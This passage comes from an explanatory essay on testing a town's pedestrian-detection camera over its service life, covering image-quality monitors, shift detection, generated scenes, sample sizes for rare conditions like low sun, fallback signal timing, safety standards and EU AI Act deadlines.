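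The score is designed to measure image quality, not whether the detector is right, so a delivery robot on a sunny day would raise no alarm even if the detector got it wrong. The score also treats each frame separately, and its alarm threshold may need resetting after a camera change.

In November 2026, three of the same researchers, Becker, Weiss and Hübner, tried to estimate the detector's performance directly in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*. They altered labelled pictures of people in 17 ways and, for each alteration, measured the detector's recall, precision and false alarms at every confidence threshold. They then trained a second network to predict these curves from the detector's internal response to a single unlabelled image. The predicted precision and recall curves had a mean error of 0.054, compared with 0.128 for always predicting the average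 curve.

The system can use the prediction to adjust its threshold. This raised recall on the altered pictures from 51% to 57%, but precision fell from 89% to 80% and false alarms per image more than doubled. A town might accept that trade-off at a crossing, where a false alarm means a few seconds of red light.

The results on real driving images were more modest. On a related measure, the monitor's error was 0.031 for vehicles and 0.036 for people, compared with 0.068 and 0.059 for the average curve. A simple monitor that used only the brightness of the picture had errors of 0.037 and 0.041, so brightness accounts for roughly four-fifths of the improvement. The monitor did worse than the average curve for people on city streets at night (0.036 against 0.021), a task close to the crossing camera's. The monitor is also least reliable in conditions unlike those it has learned.

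In the same study, the detector's performance on vehicles changed a great deal at night, but daytime rain, snow and cloud changed it little more than chance variation would. A tester with a small budget might therefore collect night data before daytime rain data, although the study's weather labels were coarse and another detector may behave differently.

Other methods compare a group of recent images with a reference group. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried three free software libraries on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on others, where the smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% in the harder case. Scores for single images separated old from new poorly. Using them to catch 95% of the new images would have meant also flagging at least 83%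 of the familiar ones. Statistical tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally worked better and improved with group size, although only some tests needed large groups.

Larger groups take longer to collect. If the crossing camera contributes one frame every ten minutes to avoid near-copies, a group of 64 takes almost 11 hours. That is fast enough to notice a fogged lens by evening but too slow to catch ten minutes of low sun. The detection rates in the study also count only groups that had really changed, so they do not measure how often a test would raise a false alarm. A test that compares dusk with noon will find a difference every day, so the town should compare dusk with earlier dusks.

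None of these signals can replace labels, but each can be used to set a clip's chance of being selected for labeling. For example, the town could label half of the most suspicious tenth of its clips and 1% of the rest, then weight each labeled clip by 2 or 100 respectively. It could use the small sample of less suspicious clips to estimate how much the software overlooks.

### Generated driving scenes

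Video world models, which generate a continuation of a driving scene, are another source of rare conditions. For example, a supplier can request snow at a crossing where none has fallen. Reis and colleagues, relying on judgement rather than measurement, rate generative AI as good for control, repetition and cost, but poor for accuracy and coverage of rare events. They rate real recordings higher on those last two.

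There is some evidence that training on generated scenes helps perception systems. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) uses a GPT-6 model to construct scenes that target a detector's current weaknesses. Training on videos of these scenes improved the detector's scores on real recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In the first round, adding about one targeted synthetic frame for every six real ones helped more than a baseline with nearly as many synthetic frames as real ones. *InstaDrive* (2026) reports that adding generated data raised a perception model's score by 3.6 points, to 51.9 out of 100.

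For testing, the generated scenes must also cause the same errors as real ones. According to *VehDyn* (2026), researchers at first judged driving world models mainly by how statistically similar their output was to real video, and supplemented this with the performance of perception or planning systems. *InstaDrive* includes a more direct check, in which a model trained on real data runs on a generated copy of the nuScenes test scenes. Similar scores on the real and generated scenes would be encouraging, but the averages can match even when the individual misses differ. A match on one dataset is also little evidence of a match in conditions outside it, such as a snowstorm.

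Outcomes also occur at the wrong frequencies in generated video. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 world models the first two seconds of 200 real recordings and had each model generate 16 continuations of each recording. They then measured quantities such as the gap to the car ahead. If a model's continuations followed the real odds, the real value would be equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the 16 generated values. It would then fall outside the generated range in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%. It did so in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 continuations.

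This experiment tested motion, not whether a detector finds people in generated snow, but it shows that a tester cannot count failures in generated videos and report the result as a failure rate. A town could accept such scenes as a way to search for failures. To use them for more than that, the supplier should generate copies of recorded January mornings and show that the detector misses the same pedestrians in the recordings and the copies. Waymo has the data to make such comparisons for its own simulations, because its cars collect weather data with the same sensors they use to drive (Waymo, 2022).

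### Labelling what is hard to see

Bad weather hides people from annotators as well as from detectors. Suppose 100 pedestrians cross in fog, annotators can see 80 of them, and the detector finds 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate is 28%. If the detector had found one of the 20 people the annotators missed, the test would have counted that detection as a false alarm.

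Annotators therefore need more information than the detector had. They can go back to the video, as the ACDC annotators did, or use a thermal camera or a second camera at the far kerb. Where they still cannot decide, they should mark the area as uncertain instead of empty. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes automated tools that now draw many labels, with experts checking difficult cases such as bad weather and partly hidden road users. Some annotators should start from an unlabelled image, because people who only correct a program's boxes may miss the same pedestrians it did.

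### What to store with each recording

A recording is much less useful if nobody can tell later what conditions it was made in. The Becker team's driving images came from BDD100K, a public collection. About 12% of its nearly 80,000 labelled images have no weather entry, and only 143 are labelled "foggy", too few to study. The label also doesn't indicate how dense the fog was. Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) describes a better practice, in which instruments on the cars measure the fog droplets.

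| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Time, place, and the sun's height and direction | Finding every clip with low sun without watching them all |
| Measured visibility, rainfall and temperature | Comparing fog at 80 metres' visibility with fog at 800 |
| Camera and lens identity, exposure settings, last cleaning | Separating wear and dirt from weather |
| Model version, with all detections and their confidence | Recalculating results for another threshold |
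| Reason for saving the clip, and its chance of selection | Weighting |
| Version of the labelling rules, and who applied them | Noticing when the labels change and the street does not |

These records also show when old footage is no longer useful. Reis and colleagues note that ISO 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles, treats the ageing of data as a separate risk from its reuse, for example with a different sensor or calibration.

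### Privacy

A camera near a school records children, faces and number plates. In the European Union, footage of recognisable people is personal data, so the town needs a legal basis for collecting it and may not keep it longer than its purpose requires. This limit conflicts with the need to keep reference footage for five years. Volunteers at the painted marks can consent to long storage, so their recordings are the natural choice for the permanent reference set. For everyone else, the camera can process most images on the spot and save only selected clips, as long as some are chosen at random.

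Blurring faces before storage protects people but also alters the images. Before deleting the originals, the town should run the detector on both versions of a sample and check that it finds the same pedestrians. Blacking out part of the view is worse for the test because it removes people from the recordings entirely. If the town masks the school gate at the school's request, it can't check whether the detector misses children who step into the road there.

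## Building a test programme for the whole service life

A test programme has to say what the town will test, how well the system must do, and how long each result counts. The procedure is:

1. List the changes that the system is likely to meet.
2. Estimate how many people each change affects and how much harm a miss would do.
3. Choose the cheapest test that the evidence supports for each change.
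4. Set a pass mark for every operating condition.
5. Plan repeat tests by season, after software updates and after part replacements.
6. Decide when each result expires.
7. Decide what the system does outside the conditions it has passed.

### Ranking the conditions and setting limits

The town starts with its list of changes over the five-year contract, adds software updates, and then has to decide which changes deserve the most effort. Some misses are more dangerous than others, because a driver may see the pedestrian in time even if the camera does not. Low sun can dazzle both the driver and the camera, so the town might give a miss in low sun ten times the weight of a miss on a clear day. The ranking below uses the crossing camera's invented miss rates.

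| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Share of all misses | Weight of one miss | Share of expected harm | Limit on unprotected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 27% | 1 | 6% | 2% |
| Night | 22% | 34% | 5 | 38% | 2% |
| Rain or fog | 6% | 19% | 3 | 12% | 3% |
| Low sun | 2% | 20% | 10 | 43% | 1% |

The weights are a matter of judgement, so the town should try others. If a miss in low sun counted only five times as much as one on a clear day, night would account for 49% of the expected harm and low sun for 28%, so these would still be the two largest sources.

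The limits in the last column are meant to give people roughly equal protection whenever they cross. The town divides 10% by the weight, then tightens the clear-day limit from 10% to 2% because a good detector can easily meet it. An unprotected miss is a pedestrian whom the camera misses while the signal still relies on it. A miss does not count if the system has already detected that its view is poor and switched to a fixed, longer crossing time.

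### Choosing the cheapest adequate test

| Expected change | Cheapest adequate test | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| School holidays, new cycle lane | Reweight existing results | When traffic counts change |
| Scooter riders count as vehicles | Relabel stored footage | When the rule changes again |
| Software update | Replay stored footage and altered copies, then run the new version silently | Every update |
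| Mounting knocked out of line | Tilt the camera on purpose, with volunteers on the painted marks | After a change of camera or mounting |
| Haze and scratches | Film with a worn camera beside a new one, in low sun and at night | Every year |
| Successor camera | Run both cameras side by side | Every change of hardware |
| Night, rain, fog, low sun | Record real conditions | Every year, in season |
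| Delivery robots | Drive a real robot over the whole crossing and record what the signal does | When a new kind appears |

Reweighting is enough to test for school holidays, because only the number of children changes. The supplier never filmed in low sun, and neither reweighting nor altered images can replace those recordings.

Stored footage makes updates much cheaper to test. Once the town has recorded and labelled several hundred pedestrians in low sun, it can run every later version of the software on the same recordings. It has to keep the recordings from the supplier, who could otherwise train on them, and replace some of them every year. If an update changes how the camera sets its exposure, the town needs new recordings, because the old ones cannot show the effect.

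### How many pedestrians are enough?

The limit for low sun is 1%. If the true rate of unprotected misses is p, the chance of seeing none among n independent pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives approximately

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No misses among 300 independent pedestrians therefore supports a rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 300 pedestrians. The town can allow some misses and still support the 1% limit if it tests more pedestrians, about 475 if it allows one miss and 775 if it allows three. The detector with a 0.5% miss rate would pass the 775-pedestrian test 46% of the time.

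Pedestrians who cross on the same morning are not independent. They share the same sun, the same wet road and the same smear on the lens, so if the camera misses one of them, it is more likely to miss the next. If a session contains m pedestrians and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the required number grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) ρ

With ten pedestrians per session and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the town needs 840 pedestrians in 84 sessions. If low sun occurs on 20 days a year and each day provides one session, testing at a single crossing would take 4.2 years, most of the five-year contract.

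The calculation is approximate because the factor describes the uncertainty of an average, not the chance of seeing no misses. Here it overestimates the number of sessions needed. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of clustered outcomes, 56 sessions would be enough. If the misses were concentrated in a few bad sessions, the number would be 68. The correlation is a bigger source of uncertainty. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the approximate formula gives 111 sessions. The town can't estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, so it has to take the figure from an earlier detector that did miss people.

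Sending more volunteers across each morning helps little. With 50 pedestrians per session, the required sessions fall only from 84 to 65, and no number of volunteers would bring them below 60. The town therefore needs more mornings, which means more crossings.

Five crossings could provide 100 sessions in a year. They should be far enough apart that one cloudy week does not affect them all, and they should face different directions. But the pooled result describes only the average crossing. Even if the camera passes at all five, the town can be 95% confident only that it would pass at more than 55% of similar crossings. The town's own crossing should therefore be one of the five, and it still needs its own test with volunteers on the painted marks.

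### Judging the worst condition

A town that accepts an overall miss rate of 3% would approve the crossing camera, which averages 2.56%, even though the camera misses a quarter of the people who cross in low sun. The town should therefore require a pass in every condition. If each pass requires 95% confidence that the miss rate is within the limit for that condition, a system that exceeds any limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, so the town does not need to correct further for the number of tests.

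Good systems can fail by chance when they must pass every test. If a good detector has a 90% chance of passing each of eight tests and the results are independent, it passes all eight only 43% of the time. Testers can reduce this risk by using larger samples or by combining conditions that affect the camera in the same way. Averaging a poor result in one condition with a good result in another would hide the problem.

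The mine study shows that an average can hide failures at particular places. When Platte and colleagues returned after 34 months, their models' precision varied greatly between the 42 places still in the test, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and was zero for three of them. A good average would not help a rescuer looking for someone in one of those three places.

### Judging an unlucky training run

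Training the same network twice on the same data can produce different results, because each run starts from different random values and uses the examples in a different order. A field test covers only the version tested, not versions retrained later.

Platte and colleagues therefore base their decision on a low quantile instead of the mean. They train one design many times with identical settings and find the 5% quantile of its precision, which only one run in 20 falls below. The design passes if that value exceeds k times the level of random guessing. The user chooses k, and the researchers tried 5 and 10.

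After 34 months, guessing among the 42 remaining places would have given a precision of 1/42, so the stricter limit was ten times that, 10/42 or 0.238. The models passed, with a 5% quantile of 0.392 over 299 training runs. The rule also limits how often the models name places that are no longer in the test. The 95% quantile of that share must stay below 27.9%, half of what guessing would give, and it was 19.8%.

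Another design shows why the mean is not enough. Of 77 training runs, 34 collapsed into models that always named the same place. The other 43 had precisions between 0.07 and 0.75. The mean was 0.325, about 31 times better than guessing, and easily passed a standard significance test, but the 5% quantile was 0.0003, far below guessing.

A supplier would probably notice a model that always gives the same answer, but smaller differences are harder to spot. In a third design, most of the 282 runs had a precision near 0.94, but eight were near 0.70. Those eight are only 2.8% of the runs, so they don't show up even in the 5% quantile. The researchers compared a model from their main experiment with these repeats and found that it belonged to the weak group. A supplier who trains only once may never learn that the same design can produce a much better model.

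The number of training runs also matters. The chance that all of 59 runs lie above the 5% quantile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If all 59 pass, the supplier can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs would pass too. This is the rule of three again, since 3/59 is about 5%. If only ten runs are done and all pass, the supplier can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of future runs would pass. For the small networks in the mine study, 59 runs take 22 hours on one graphics processor. A large detector would need far more computing time, but a supplier that changes only the last stage of training between updates could repeat just that stage.

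For the crossing camera, a higher miss rate is worse, so the highest of the 59 miss rates has to stay below the limit in each condition. The limit should come from the harm table, because a camera that does ten times better than guessing can still perform poorly. If the town tests every version on its stored footage before installing it, it will catch most unlucky training runs anyway. The quantile then mainly shows how often the town will have to reject an update.

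Repeated training runs all use the same data, so they cannot show how results would differ in another winter or at another crossing. In the mine, the middle half of a stable design's training runs typically spanned about 0.015 in precision, while the uncertainty from the choice of places ran from 0.33 to 0.48.

### Calibrating artificial fog against real fog

The town may still want to test updates in artificial fog, because it can vary the density and add fog to scenes it has never filmed in bad weather. It should check the results against a small field sample before relying on them.

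To start the programme, testers record 300 pedestrians on 30 foggy mornings and measure visibility with an instrument. They then add artificial fog of the same density to clear footage of similar people in similar positions, and run the same detector on both sets of footage. Suppose the detector misses 8% of people in real fog and 5% in artificial fog. The miss rate in real fog is then 1.6 times the rate in artificial fog.

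That ratio is very uncertain. With ten pedestrians per morning and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 people provide only as much information as about 107 independent ones. The real miss rate could therefore be from about 3% to 13%, and the ratio from 0.6 to 2.6. To be safe, the town should use the high end of the ratio. If its limit in real fog is 3%, it should accept an update only if the miss rate in artificial fog is below about 1.1%.

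Thickening the artificial fog until the detector misses 8% there too would prove little, because a tester can make almost any alteration match one number. It is more useful to check whether the same ratio holds for other detectors, as in this invented example.

| Detector | Misses in artificial fog | Misses in real fog | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Previous version | 9% | 14% | 1.6 |
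| Rival product, trained on the same artificial fog | 2% | 15% | 7.5 |

The town could use artificial fog to screen updates from its present supplier, but not to compare that supplier with the rival. Two versions are weak evidence even for screening, so the town should add data from each winter's real fog to the calibration. It also has to recalibrate if the supplier starts training on artificial fog or if the camera changes.

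Artificial and real fog can cause the same number of misses but at different positions, so the town should also add the artificial fog to its clear recordings of volunteers on the painted marks and compare the results at each mark with those from the real foggy recordings.

### Testing the check on the camera's view

The crossing camera misses 25% of people in low sun, so it can meet the 1% limit only if degradation detection catches nearly all of those failures. The rate of unprotected misses is

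P(unprotected miss) = P(miss) × P(no warning in time | miss)

With a miss rate of 25%, the check may fail to warn in time for at most 4% of the people the detector misses.

Whether a warning comes in time depends on the signal. Suppose the software keeps a pedestrian in memory for three seconds after the camera loses sight of them, and the signal takes half a second to switch to the longer crossing time. The warning then has to come within 2.5 seconds of that loss, or the signal may release traffic while someone is still on the road.

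To test this, the town closes the road to traffic and volunteers walk across while a technician shines a strong lamp into the lens or covers it with a dirty filter. Suppose the detector loses a volunteer in 200 trials, and the check warns within 2.5 seconds in 176 of them, warns later in 14, and gives no warning in 10. The success rate is 88%, because only warnings within 2.5 seconds count. Including the late warnings would raise it to 95%. The rate of unprotected misses is 25% × 12%, or 3%, so the camera fails the test.

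The average warning time would hide this, especially if the tester left out the ten trials with no warning. The share of trials that met the deadline is a better figure to report. The town also needs trials in real low sun, because a lamp does not light the street or the pedestrians the way the sun does.

False warnings need a separate test in good conditions. If the system checks its view once a minute for 16 hours a day, and 1% of the checks on a good view raise a false alarm, the signal gets about ten false warnings a day. If each one triggers five minutes of longer crossing times, drivers face unnecessarily long waits for about 48 minutes a day. The supplier may then raise the alarm threshold, which reduces false warnings but also causes the system to miss more bad views. Both tests should therefore be repeated after any change to the threshold.

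NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off. For updates meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, it asks about any resulting change in missed detections. It also asks how long after an alert the system hands over control, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. A town could ask its supplier the same questions. The last one is especially useful because the town then knows which conditions need another safeguard.

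The agency's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can clear by itself, such as rain that its wipers can remove. A crossing camera with a heated lens could similarly clear condensation. The town should test how long that takes and what the signal does in the meantime.

### When a result expires

A test result applies to one combination of software version, camera, lens condition, view and labelling rules. If any of these changes, the results that depend on it are no longer valid. A new lens, for example, invalidates the results for low sun and night, but not the traffic counts.

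Gradual changes call for an expiry date. If the measured miss rate, with its margin of error, lies below the limit, the town can divide the remaining gap by the expected rate of change:

time to expiry = (limit − upper estimate of the miss rate) / increase per month

Suppose the upper estimate with a clean lens is 1.5%, the limit is 2%, and dirt adds 0.25 percentage points a month. The test result is then valid for two months after each cleaning. Cleaning restores the original performance only if dirt alone caused the decline, so a quick check on the painted marks should follow each cleaning.

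Winter results are harder to extend to later years. In the earlier example, the miss rates of two winters typically differed by 2.8 points. If a camera passes by one point in its first winter, the town has little reason to assume it will pass the next. The town should treat the result as provisional until it has results from several winters, and test a small sample in the first weeks of darkness each winter. It should also recount exposure every year, because a new school entrance could double the number of children who cross in low sun.

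### What happens outside the tested conditions

When no valid test result covers the current conditions, the signal should not rely on the camera. It can use a fixed crossing time long enough for slow walkers. On a road 12 metres wide, a person walking at 0.8 metres per second needs 15 seconds. Someone slower would still be at risk, so the town should measure how long people take at this crossing, including those with walking frames.

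Some conditions can be detected without the camera. The sun's position can be calculated from the date and time, so the signal can switch to the fixed time whenever the sun is close to the camera's line of sight. The signal will sometimes switch unnecessarily under cloud, when there is no glare, but this method doesn't rely on detecting glare from the camera's own images. A visibility sensor can trigger the same switch in fog.

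As supplied, the crossing camera could meet the limits only on clear days. It misses 1% of people in those conditions, but the town still needs a sample large enough to support the 2% limit. At night it misses 4%, and degradation detection would help little because the system may classify the view as good. The town could use the fixed time at night, ask the supplier to retrain the detector, or install a better street lamp and test again.

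The rule should also cover unfamiliar objects and expired test results. If the software flags an unknown object on the road, the signal holds traffic for a set time and saves the recording. If a technician replaces the camera and nobody repeats the tests, the signal stays on fixed timing until somebody does.

### What the standards ask

Three standards cover many of the same topics, though they were written mainly for vehicles. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is not good enough, such as when a camera with no broken parts fails in glare. It asks the maker to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the known hazardous scenarios, and gather evidence that the remaining unknown ones pose an acceptably low risk. This work continues after release, as new hazards are discovered.

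ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI in road vehicles, including managing data sets over their life and monitoring in service. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It also calls for indicators that show when the argument no longer holds. At the crossing, one such indicator could be the share of pedestrians who cross in low sun. If that share rises from 2% to 5%, the town has to revisit its ranking.

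None of the three standards specifies a miss rate or a number of pedestrians for a case like this. A supplier can follow them carefully and still choose too small a sample, so the town should ask for the sample size and the number of independent sessions as well as the name of the standard.

### What European law asks, and from when

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Platte and colleagues note that the maker must also declare levels of accuracy and robustness in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires a monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on performance throughout a system's lifetime (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). Deployers such as the town may supply some of those data.

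The crossing camera probably counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in transport infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and guidance from the AI Act Service Desk mentions road traffic. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A camera that keeps traffic stopped for pedestrians fits that description, though one that only counts cars for the planning office probably does not.

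The same amendment postponed Article 15. It applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

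Article 72 was not postponed, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in *Article 113*. But the rules that define high-risk systems apply only from the later dates, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect before then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

Systems already in service get more time. If the town installs its camera in spring 2027, the high-risk rules apply at first only if the design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. But because the camera is intended for a public authority, the supplier and the town have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. That date falls in the fourth year of the contract, so the contract should already specify who will pay for the tests and who will keep the records.

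Articles 15 and 72 of the Act do not apply to driverless cars, because EU vehicle approval laws are in Section B of Annex I and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under that section. The EU moved machinery into the same section in 2026, so warehouse robots will face equivalent requirements through machinery law, which the Commission must amend in time for August 2028.

### The objection of cost

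A small town could reasonably object that this programme costs more than the camera. The 84 sessions in low sun alone would take 336 person-hours, with two people spending two hours on each, and would cover 2% of the pedestrians.

The town could share the work with others, which answers much of the objection. Five towns with the same camera would spend about 67 hours each, and a supplier with 40 customers could organise the sessions and spread the work further. Shared tests cannot fully cover the angles and shadows particular to each crossing, but a local check on the painted marks takes only an afternoon.

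Bad systems also fail quickly. In the beta-binomial model, a camera that misses 25% of people in low sun has about a 99% chance of missing at least one within three sessions of ten pedestrians. If the town runs the cheapest and hardest tests first and stops when the camera fails, it pays for all 84 sessions only when the camera is good. The town could also skip the sessions and use the fixed crossing time in low sun. Drivers would then wait longer on some mornings, but that may be acceptable if the town no longer has to prove that the camera works.

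Delay is a more serious objection, because if a new version is better, every month of testing keeps the worse detector in use. The town can therefore give updates an easier test, checking only whether the new version does at least as well as the old one in every condition on the stored footage. Because both versions are tested on the same people, a modest sample can settle this. The town can then install the update but keep the fixed crossing time wherever neither version has met the limit.
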